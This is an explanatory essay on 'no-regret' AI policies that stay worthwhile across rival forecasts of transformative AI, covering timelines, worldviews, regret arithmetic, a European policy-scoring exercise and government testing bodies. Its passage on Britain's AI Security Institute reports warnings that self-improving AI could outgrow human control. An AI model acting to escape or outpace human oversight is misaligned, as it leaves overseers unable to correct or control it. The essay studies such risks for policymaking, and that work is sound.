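# No-regret and low-regret AI policies across rival forecasts

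## What a no-regret AI policy is and why people want one

A no-regret AI policy is a measure that its supporters consider worth its cost whether transformative AI arrives within a few years or only after several decades. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The usual examples are modest measures such as hiring engineers into ministries, testing new models at public expense, and requiring AI companies to publish what they do about safety. Supporters recommend them because governments have to make AI policy now, while forecasts of AI progress differ by decades.

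Forecasts of fast and slow AI progress call for opposite policies. A government that expected transformative AI within two years might require outside testing of every powerful model before release, impose strict security on AI laboratories and accept the expense. One that expected it around 2050 could wait, watch how people use the technology and avoid burdening a young industry with rules for dangers nobody has yet seen. Either government would face serious consequences if its forecast were wrong.

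The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, describes two mistakes that he thinks are common among policymakers in this position. They may treat expert uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they may wait for the experts to settle the matter, but Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are already under way, when only blunt and hurried responses remain. With a list of measures that are worthwhile under every forecast, a government could act now without choosing a date.

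### How far apart the forecasts are

In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is a prediction of when transformative AI, or some stated milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Forecasters choose different milestones, so their dates need careful comparison.

The earliest dates come from a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the group's median forecasts for an "automated coder", a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the same group in November 2026, forecasts a stronger milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than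 employ the best human team in the world without AI.

Later dates come from surveys and from forecasters outside the group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, gives the results of a large survey of AI researchers. Ord adds his own estimate and that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI.

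| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
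| AI researchers, survey of 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, survey of 2023 | Full automation of human labour | 2116 |

Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions asked. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task gave 2116 for automating all labour, which requires firms to adopt the machines as well as laboratories to build them. But Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions even after agreeing on definitions.

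Individual forecasters are unsure too. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for an AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord calculated that this meant a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A president who trusted only Kokotajlo would still have had to plan for all four cases.

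The dates also move in both directions. Kokotajlo's forecast went from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, then came forward again in early 2026. In August the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His main reason was an investigation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, into how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

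That is serious evidence, but outsiders cannot examine all of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Lifland and colleagues rushed to publish because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. The AI researchers in the large survey answered in 2023, long before METR reported.

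In the same month, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Naam looked at how OpenAI and Google staff use AI on real work and found that it completes far shorter tasks than the fast forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts had projected. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has released nothing as detailed. He and METR could both be right about what they saw, because METR measured the pace of research progress at one company and Naam measured the length of tasks at two others.

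A law written for any one of these dates would have looked prudent, then premature, then late in less than two years. Even people who expect early arrival conclude from this that a plan shouldn't depend on a single date. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it fails when no such researcher arrives in 2027.

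### The worldviews behind the dates

In this debate, a worldview is a connected set of beliefs about how fast AI advances, how it spreads and which dangers matter most. Two texts from April 2025 have become the standard statements of the opposing worldviews.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes one course AI development might take. It is useful for testing a plan but is not offered as a prediction. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, summarised the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and the better models speed it up further. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile the US government draws the AI companies into a role like that of defence contractors, China steals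 the leading American model, and the two countries race. The feedback loop matters for policy because it leaves governments so little time between the first unmistakable warning and the point at which they can no longer affect the outcome that an agency needing three years to hire its staff would open too late. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed they had described.

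Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, set out the other worldview in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories needed nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, with people remaining in control throughout.

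The two sides disagree mainly about whether fast progress in the laboratory produces fast change outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily quickly, because the delays come from building and adopting products. METR's findings about Anthropic therefore do not refute them. Kokotajlo's group would answer that AI able to do its own research could become dangerous before hospitals and law firms adopt it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them, and they were puzzled when readers adopted their view merely because GPT-5 had disappointed them. If they are right, no single model release will settle the question for a government.

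Other people see regulation as the main danger. The US Vice President, JD Vance, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Sarma and colleagues describe the reasoning behind this view without endorsing it. Compliance costs burden start-ups more than large incumbents, obstacles to open-source development concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions can cripple defensive uses of AI. Rules may also discourage research, and the inventions lost that way can't be counted. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this concern. They argue that drastic interventions designed for a superintelligence that is hard to control would make things much worse if AI proves to be a normal technology. But they want regulation where AI is used in areas in which errors have serious consequences, and they cite the trading curbs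 that followed the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. People who see regulation as the main danger will doubt that even a light duty on AI companies is a no-regret policy, whenever advanced AI arrives.

### Where the phrase comes from

Climate policymakers faced the same difficulty around 1990. Scientists expected warming but could not say how much or how soon, and cutting emissions looked expensive. In January 1989 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, told a working group of the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, that governments should begin with steps they could already justify on other grounds, such as using energy more efficiently and replanting forests. Politicians and economists came to call this a "no regrets" policy.

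In its 1995 Second Assessment Report, the IPCC defined no-regrets measures as those whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society, not counting the benefits of limiting climate change. It also called them measures "worth doing anyway". For instance, a landlord who insulates a draughty building recovers the money through lower fuel bills, so he loses nothing even if the warming proves mild. Economists have disputed how often such savings are fully realized.

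This test is strict because a measure passes only if its side benefits alone cover its cost. The AI equivalent would be a measure that pays for itself even if AI turns out to be no more disruptive than ordinary office software.

### How the idea entered AI policy

The idea of a no-regret policy appeared in AI policy before the term did. *AI & Policy 1/3*, an old post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written when governments from China to Tunisia were drawing up AI strategies that barely mentioned transformative AI. Its writer, who had experience of British policymaking, argued that nobody could yet tell which specific rules would help, so governments should build what lets later officials decide well: flexible laws, expert staff, good data and regulators with some independence. He called such policies "robustly positive", but said he had only medium confidence and worried that he favoured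 institutional reform because he knew it best.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University advised Congress that the initial steps "can be very similar across different time horizons", whether one worries about the limits of today's AI or its future risks. It recommended a common system for reporting harm from AI, continuous monitoring for new technologies that may need oversight, shared standards for outside testing, and federal hiring based on skills instead of degrees.

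The phrase itself arrived in March 2025, when Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter, applied it to AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. He believed that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but he was uneasy about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right. So far, he wrote, he had argued for measures that are useful on short and long timelines alike, and he gave four examples:

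- building up a group of independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI models;
- encouraging governments to monitor the economy more closely, so that they can see changes that AI causes;
- investing in chip manufacturing, electricity generation and similar infrastructure;
- investing more in the security of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

He called these minimal actions "no regret" because each would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. Some help institutions see and handle the changes that technology brings, and others help companies build and secure better technology. He thought they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027.

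Clark's test is looser than the IPCC's. He asked whether a measure would be useful, while the IPCC asks whether its benefits cover its cost, and all three of his dates assume that powerful AI arrives by 2040. A chip factory or power station built for AI demand that never comes could be an expensive mistake, so his third example would have trouble passing the IPCC's test. Anthropic buys a lot of chips and electricity and stands to gain from that example, which is a reason to want an independent case for it. Whether a measure counts as no-regret also depends on how a government carries it out. Clark put a voluntary market for independent evaluation on his no-regret list, but he counted a legal requirement for outside testing before release among the steps a government might come to regret.

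Later writers have considered a wider range of futures. Sarma and colleagues describe "robust-across-scenarios" investments, which remain useful if transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods very different from today's. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends and forums for international coordination, because these are general institutional capacities that do not depend on a particular kind of AI. They contrast these with strategies that make sense only on one timeline, such as aggressive safety requirements in the near term. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, have a similar category. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay's policy proposals, they sort their measures into four groups, one of which is interventions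 that help whatever course AI takes. They and the *AI 2027* writers have since published a joint statement of their common ground.

### Regret, no regret and low regret

In decision theory, the regret of a choice in a given scenario is the difference between its result and the result of the best available choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can spend £100 million on a laboratory for testing AI models. If AI advances slowly, the laboratory's advice saves the government £80 million on bad purchases, so building it has a regret of £20 million. If AI advances fast, the laboratory prevents £5 billion of damage, so not building it has a regret of £4.9 billion.

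A no-regret measure is one that its supporters say is worth its cost in every scenario they consider. The laboratory fails that standard because it loses money in the slow scenario. It is a low-regret measure, meaning one that may lose a little in some scenarios. Both labels depend on which scenarios the supporter considers. A measure that passes in scenarios for 2030, 2035 and 2040 may still fail in one for 2027, or in one where AI disappoints.

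Five measures recur in recommendations of this kind, and together they make up the low-regret package:

- **Government expertise:** hiring and keeping officials who understand how AI systems work.
- **Public model testing:** paying for government bodies or independent organisations to examine what AI models can do, including what they could do in the wrong hands.
- **Transparency rules:** requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, to publish safety information for anyone to read.
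- **Incident reporting:** collecting accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, so that a government body can learn from them.
- **Compute monitoring:** keeping track of the computing power, or "compute", that companies use to train and run AI.

Only public testing comes close to an item on Clark's list. CSET's advice contains clear precedents for expertise and incident reporting, and compute monitoring is a more specific form of the trend-tracking that the RAND researchers recommend. Transparency rules and incident reporting can impose legal duties on private companies, so they are harder to call no-regret than a laboratory or hiring programme that the government funds itself.

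## How a measure can be tested against rival forecasts

People who call an AI policy "no-regret" may mean one of three things. Some mean that it is worth its cost in every scenario. Others mean that it may fail in some scenarios but loses little when it does. A few expect that the money will probably achieve nothing, but argue that the policy is worth its cost on average because one scenario matters so much. Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others.

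### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

The hypothetical £100 million testing laboratory would save a government £80 million if AI advances slowly and £5 billion if it advances fast.

A claim that the laboratory pays for itself in every scenario must hold in the least favourable one. The £20 million loss under slow progress disproves it, however unlikely slow progress may be. This test requires no forecast. Auditors already know how to collect the kind of evidence it needs: what the laboratory costs, which bad purchases its advice prevented, and whether a cheaper adviser would have prevented them too.

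A supporter who claims that a government would lose little by funding the laboratory has to find an upper limit on the loss. This is fairly easy, because the government can hardly lose more than the laboratory's budget unless the laboratory's advice does harm. The loss from a legal duty on private companies is harder to limit, because a company may delay a product, withdraw it from a country or never start work on it, and none of these responses appears in a public budget. The supporter also has to say what the loss is small compared with. A loss of £20 million is tiny in a national budget but could be most of a small agency's annual spending.

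The claim that the laboratory pays for itself on average needs the most evidence. It requires a probability for each scenario, an estimate of the damage in the fast scenario, and reasons to believe that the laboratory would prevent that damage. With the figures above, the laboratory pays for itself on average if the fast scenario has a probability of more than about 0.4%, which almost every forecaster would grant. But if it prevented £500 million of damage instead of £5 billion, the required probability would rise to nearly 5%. If its findings came too late for anyone to use, no probability would be high enough. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how much damage the laboratory would prevent, which is the hardest figure to check.

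A measure can also be better than doing nothing in every scenario and still have a large regret, because its regret is measured against the best of the alternatives that analysts thought to include.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can do nothing, adopt a light package of the kind described above, or require a licence to build or release a powerful AI model. The figures below are invented and the units are arbitrary. Negative numbers are losses.

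| Policy | Slow progress | Middling progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| Light package | −1 | 5 | −80 |
| Strict licensing | −20 | −5 | −30 |

In the slow scenario nothing goes badly wrong, so the package wastes 1 and licensing wastes 20 by holding back a harmless industry. In the middle scenario the package does some good with little downside. In the fast scenario the package reduces the damage only from 100 to 80, and only licensing prevents most of the harm.

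A policy's regret in each column is the best result in that column minus the policy's own result. The best results are 0, 5 and −30.

| Policy | Slow | Middling | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 15 | 70 | 70 |
| Light package | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict licensing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Compared with doing nothing, the package does better by 15 in the middle scenario and by 20 in the fast one, and worse by 1 in the slow one. But its largest regret is 50, against 20 for licensing. Planners who follow the "minimax regret" rule, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, would choose licensing here.

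If licensing cost 60 in the slow scenario instead of 20, its largest regret would rise to 60, and the package, still at 50, would become the better choice under the same rule. If the government never considered licensing, the best available result in the fast scenario would be the package's own −80, and the package's regrets would become 1, 0 and 0. Its largest regret would fall from 50 to 1, although the package itself had not changed. Anyone who calls a measure low-regret has therefore chosen, perhaps without noticing, what to compare it with.

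Forecasts can be used to weight a measure's result in each scenario by that scenario's probability. A government that gives the slow, middle and fast scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% can expect −13 from doing nothing, −7.1 from the package and −16.5 from licensing, so it should prefer the package. With probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, the averages are −43, −30.8 and −19.5, and licensing is best. The package beats doing nothing in both cases, and does so whenever the combined probability of the middle and fast scenarios is more than about 6%. Whether it beats licensing depends on how likely fast progress is, which forecasters disagree about.

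### Scoring a list of policies by judgement

Few governments have figures good enough for such a table, so people who want a list of robust policies usually rely on expert judgement. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, a 2026 report from a European think tank, is a detailed example. Its staff began with over 40 candidate policies for Europe and kept the twenty that they expected to perform well in five scenarios:

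- **Plateau:** AI improves steadily but meets diminishing returns, because data runs short and systems remain unreliable. Models that anyone can download and modify spread widely.
- **Big AI:** progress continues at its present pace and a few firms come to dominate it.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete over AI, and safety gives way to speed.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments together to negotiate safety standards.
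- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate their own research and development, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

Seven staff members scored each candidate policy separately. They gave it one to three points each for urgency, political tractability (how easily it could win support) and difficulty of implementation. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario and noted any in which it might do harm. Each scorer then reported their overall confidence and voted for ten favourites. The think tank kept policies with strong results across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes.

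The scorers also flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more of the seven saw significant dangers in particular scenarios, or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. A flag did not remove a policy from the list, but it meant that the policy needed care.

Asking every scorer where a policy could backfire is a strength, because advocates seldom ask themselves that question. But the threshold of three is rather forgiving. If each of the seven scorers has a one in four chance of spotting some danger, and they judge independently, at least three will spot it only about 24% of the time. People who work together are also likely to overlook the same things.

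Outsiders had little part in the exercise. The think tank used its own scenarios, which it had developed in workshops with experts. Many of the candidates came from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which argues that Europe needs a plan to prepare for human-level AI. Three of the six people who wrote *AI Preparedness* (Janků, Bogerd and colleagues), the online catalogue of the twenty policies, had also helped to write that paper. The catalogue describes each policy as "stress-tested". This doesn't make the list wrong, but it leaves open whether a critic of AI regulation, or someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology, would have kept the same twenty.

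The scoring counted costs only as part of the difficulty of implementation. The notes on how each policy performs in the five scenarios use words like "critical", "valuable" and "less urgent", and none of the twenty records a net loss. One recommendation is to reduce Europe's dependence on imported energy, materials and military protection. The Centre for Future Generations warns that this would probably keep consumer prices and inflation higher in Europe than in the United States or China. Europeans would pay those higher prices in Plateau too, but the note on that scenario mentions only the benefit of being harder to pressure.

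Another recommendation is a "CERN for AI", an international research institution modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would study trustworthy AI with computing power on the scale that the leading companies use. The think tank insists that a small version would have negligible influence, yet it expects "limited downside" in the Plateau scenario because expertise in safety would remain useful. That may be true of the expertise, but a large computer bought for progress that never comes would clearly be a regret, and the think tank gives no figures to weigh against its cost.

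The top recommendation is a unified capital market for the European Union. Member states would harmonise their insolvency laws and financial supervision to let investors move money freely across all 27 countries. The think tank points out that European pension assets were about 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States, and that AI companies need a lot of capital. Many economists and officials want this reform for reasons unrelated to AI, so it may come closer than any other recommendation on the list to the climate negotiators' standard of being worth doing anyway. It is also very hard to achieve, and the scorers gave it the lowest mark for political tractability. A test that selects a reform like this one identifies sound economic policy as much as AI policy, and half of the twenty recommendations reach well beyond AI.

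The think tank acknowledges that its method also treats each policy separately. Yet it tells governments not to pick favourites from the list, because partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results". The CERN for AI would need the new data centres, for instance, and Europe couldn't credibly threaten to withhold its chip-making equipment while it depended on others for energy. Governments rarely adopt twenty policies at once, and if the think tank is right, a policy's score is a poor guide to what a government would gain by adopting it alone.

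The think tank also preferred policies that are robust and politically feasible to those that suit only one scenario or would meet strong opposition. That is reasonable for a list of recommendations, but it excludes options such as strict licensing, which may be poor in most scenarios and by far the best in one. The twenty remaining policies appear better than doing nothing, but nobody has measured their regret.

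One design feature on the list does help to limit losses. The think tank wants governments to create "Special Compute Zones", where companies can build data centres quickly because officials have already approved the sites and arranged the power connections. Companies pay for the buildings, and most of that spending happens only if demand for AI grows. If it doesn't, the government loses little more than some planning work, whereas a state that builds its own data centre has to spend the money before it knows whether demand will grow.

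Of the five measures in the low-regret package, only government hiring appears on the list by name. The scorers rated it very urgent, essential in Takeoff and Arms Race, and valuable even in Plateau, where they thought the stakes were lower. Transparency appears indirectly, in a proposal to promote the EU's code of practice for AI developers abroad, as does tracking of AI chips, in research into ways of checking international agreements. Incident reporting is not on the list.

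### Deciding what can wait

Sarma and colleagues approach the same problem by asking what evidence a policy should wait for. They begin with the familiar argument that governments should plan for transformative AI to arrive early, because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. If it arrived in the early 2030s and a government wasn't ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators might respond in confusion. If it arrived in 2050, a government that had prepared early would only have hired experts and built testing facilities sooner than necessary.

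They then explain why this argument is not enough. The harm from being unprepared is vivid and easy to trace to a cause, while the harm from too much caution is spread across many people and appears late, so officials tend to underrate it. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of precaution, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

The invented table has the same problem. Adopting the package instead of nothing wastes 1 in the slow scenario and saves 20 in the fast one, so preparing looks sensible. But adopting licensing instead of the package wastes 19 in the slow scenario and saves 50 in the fast one, so someone who considered only the difference between the two figures would take that step too. A further step to banning AI research might look just as attractive, because the argument supports doing something without showing where to stop.

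Sarma and colleagues list robust investments, chosen because they perform "reasonably well across multiple plausible futures". This describes measures that lose little. Elsewhere they say that such investments deserve priority whatever one believes about timelines, which is closer to claiming that the measures are worthwhile in every scenario. They don't work through the scenarios one by one or estimate losses, so their list is a considered opinion, less tested than the think tank's.

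Their advice on timing is more useful, because they match each area of policy to a different signal:

- **Security and safety** policies should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, before companies sell them. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Here governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- **Support for research and industry** should continue steadily, since research programmes and training take years to bear fruit and stopping and starting them is expensive.
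- **Help for workers** can respond to measurable changes in jobs, wages and productivity.

A government can wait for job losses before it pays out more in unemployment insurance, but it has to build the payment system beforehand, because legislation and administration take years. The policy therefore has one part that a government should start under any forecast and another that depends on events.

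Within the low-regret package, hiring people who can test an AI model is a smaller commitment than forbidding companies to release models that fail the test. A government can hire the testers under almost any forecast and put off the ban until it has more evidence. Supporters obscure this difference when they describe both measures as "testing".

The plan works only if officials change course when the evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make a government stop assuming that progress will be slow: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and automation of more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single milestone changed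 policy dramatically. The right response to a milestone also depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. This caution is sensible, but it weakens the case for waiting, because officials who did not act on earlier milestones may not act on the next one.

Three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, drafted the RAND report, which affects its weight as evidence. Readers can still judge its arguments on their merits, but its agreement with other people's lists of sensible AI policies is not independent confirmation, because language models learn from existing writing, including such lists. The companies that made the three models would also have to comply with some of the policies. However, the researchers thank Kokotajlo and Narayanan, among others, for their feedback, which suggests that people with opposed worldviews saw the argument before publication.

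### When one scenario carries the argument

In April 2026 Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, made the case for a much larger effort. Christoph Winter is the director of LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow there. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they quickly build the ability to regulate well. Their measures include reporting and transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and the recruitment of more experts than governments currently need. They build the case on four assumptions:

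1. There is a real possibility that companies will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that is so important for both civilian and military purposes will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait for the technology to arrive first.

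They call the strategy radical because they argue that governments should be willing to devote "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to it. In their view, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of a positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over. They concede that their measures would "mostly be redundant" if progress stops and transformative AI is no longer in prospect.

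The claim is that the measures help on average, and the concession rules out the stronger claim that they help in every case. Winter and Bullock write that their steps would help regardless of when and how transformative AI is developed, but they don't claim that the steps would help if it is never developed.

Whether a programme with a small chance of working is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the benefit. A programme that costs £100 million and has a 5% chance of working breaks even if success is worth £2 billion. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth £2 trillion. Preventing a war or a global pandemic might be worth that much, but "some positive impact" need not be. In the invented table, a government that gave the slow scenario 95% and the fast one 5% would gain an average of only 0.05 by choosing the package over nothing.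 The 5% also has to be the chance that transformative AI arrives, the measure is ready by then, and it changes what happens. If someone put those chances at 30%, 50% and 10%, the measure would have a 1.5% chance of working.

The ten-year assumption is fairly easy to accept because it requires only that arrival within ten years be a real possibility, which is much weaker than being likely. Ord points out in his essay for Forethought that leading forecasts spread over very long periods. Every estimate in a 2023 summary by Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide, and the intervals in the large survey of AI researchers ran from years to centuries. So a researcher whose median date is 2047 may still think arrival within ten years is quite possible. The assumption excludes only people who give that prospect almost no chance, and they have the least reason to pay for the measures.

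The same reasoning could justify very bad policies without the limits Winter and Bullock place on it. Advocates of strict precaution also multiply a small probability by an enormous harm, and conclude that governments should stop AI development. Winter and Bullock call that argument sound in theory but resist its conclusion. Restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states, and powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Nobody can be sure a ban would reduce the danger, so multiplying by an enormous harm might support a ban or count against one.

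Winter and Bullock therefore apply their arithmetic only to measures that they think could do little harm. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announces the essay, describes these as policies that increase safety "without imposing significant costs on innovation". Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They claim that AI companies would lose little from such measures. Taxpayers might lose a great deal, so for them the claim is only that the measures are worthwhile on average. Arithmetic about taxpayers' money cannot answer a critic who thinks the burden on companies is heavier.

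Winter and Bullock also take seriously the possibility that governments will misuse what they build. Officials might use new powers too early, and a government might turn them against its political opponents. Winter and Bullock therefore leave out any broad expansion of emergency powers, although such powers would be useful in the disaster they want governments to be ready for. They judge that skill in testing models is much less open to abuse. This distinction is sensible but rests on their judgement, and it shows that a measure with a large possible benefit needs an equally careful search for its possible harms.

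Giving heavy weight to one scenario can also crowd out useful work for the others. Winter and Bullock's plan may have almost unlimited money, but the number of people who could do the work is limited. Ord recommends that governments hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that professionals already working on AI risk may have gone further and begun to bet on it. Founding a research field or training students can take years to produce results, so such work looks pointless to anyone who plans only for the next three years. Ord once held back from writing another book because he thought it would come out too late. He now finds that argument weaker, because a book needs about five years to have an effect and he sees only about a one in five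 chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time.

They add a second decision to the invented table. The −80 for the light package assumes that the government never does anything more. Suppose instead that its new experts see fast progress coming and the government introduces licensing late, which limits the damage to 45. The package's regrets are then 1, 0 and 15, so its largest regret is lower than the 20 for immediate licensing. This holds as long as the package's result in the fast scenario is better than −50. Winter and Bullock suggest one way to speed up the second decision, which is for a legislature to pass "if-then" rules in advance that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. But if officials misread slow progress as fast and imposed licensing, the government would lose 1 from the package and 20 from the licences, slightly more than if it had started with licensing.

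Winter and Bullock also argue that people who would prefer strict rules now should support the modest list in the meantime, because measures such as an international ban on advanced AI development have no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. In the table, this amounts to removing the row for licensing, which cuts the package's largest regret from 50 to 1. That is fair advice for a minister who has to choose a bill this year, but the package on its own would still allow 80 units of damage in the fast scenario.

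## Building technical expertise inside government

A government that starts with light measures and plans to tighten them if AI advances quickly needs officials who can recognise fast progress. Winter and Bullock consider recruiting and keeping such people the most important part of preparing to govern AI. The Centre for Future Generations says all of its recommendations need technical staff inside government to work well.

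Even when ministers buy outside advice, officials who know little about AI struggle to ask consultants the right questions or to choose between experts who disagree. Outside studies can also be slow. The think tank gives the example of the Dutch government, which asked its Scientific Council for Government Policy to study AI and public values. After three and a half years, the council published a 500-page report, *Mission AI*, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report never mentions large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In-house staff might have overlooked them too, but they could have corrected their advice within weeks.

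### What the expertise consists of

A government needs people who can test a model themselves. Running a standard exam isn't enough, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Testers also have to experiment with the software around a model to find out how much it can do, and read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed only because the question was faulty.

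Some of this work needs secure facilities and security clearances. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, for example, requires knowledge that governments keep secret. IFP therefore expects the American testing body to develop such tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

The testers also need access to the models. Developers keep their newest systems private until release, so a government that wants to see them earlier needs an agreement with the company or a law that compels access. Finally, the testers need a way to report to someone who can act on what they find, such as a minister, a regulator or the agency that protects the power grid.

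In 2026 the United States had an AI testing body but no good way to connect it with the rest of the government. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks unaided. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

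The route worked better in Britain later that year. On 30 November the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's directors warned that AI companies were getting closer to systems that improve themselves without human involvement. They believed that AI's abilities could outgrow human control but were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee. He then created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's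 *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

He had other reasons to act besides the letter. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the work and pensions ministry had just been forced to take services offline by a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted. But he could check what the companies told him against a written assessment from his own staff.

### The British, American and European bodies

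Three bodies do most of this work in Western governments. AISI is part of the British science and technology ministry. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

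| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Appropriation would cover about 28 technical staff at IFP's rates | Commission planned for more than 140 staff of all kinds in 2024 |
| Hiring record | Former OpenAI and DeepMind staff within months | Departures, and no permanent director since July 2026 | Mostly junior recruits |
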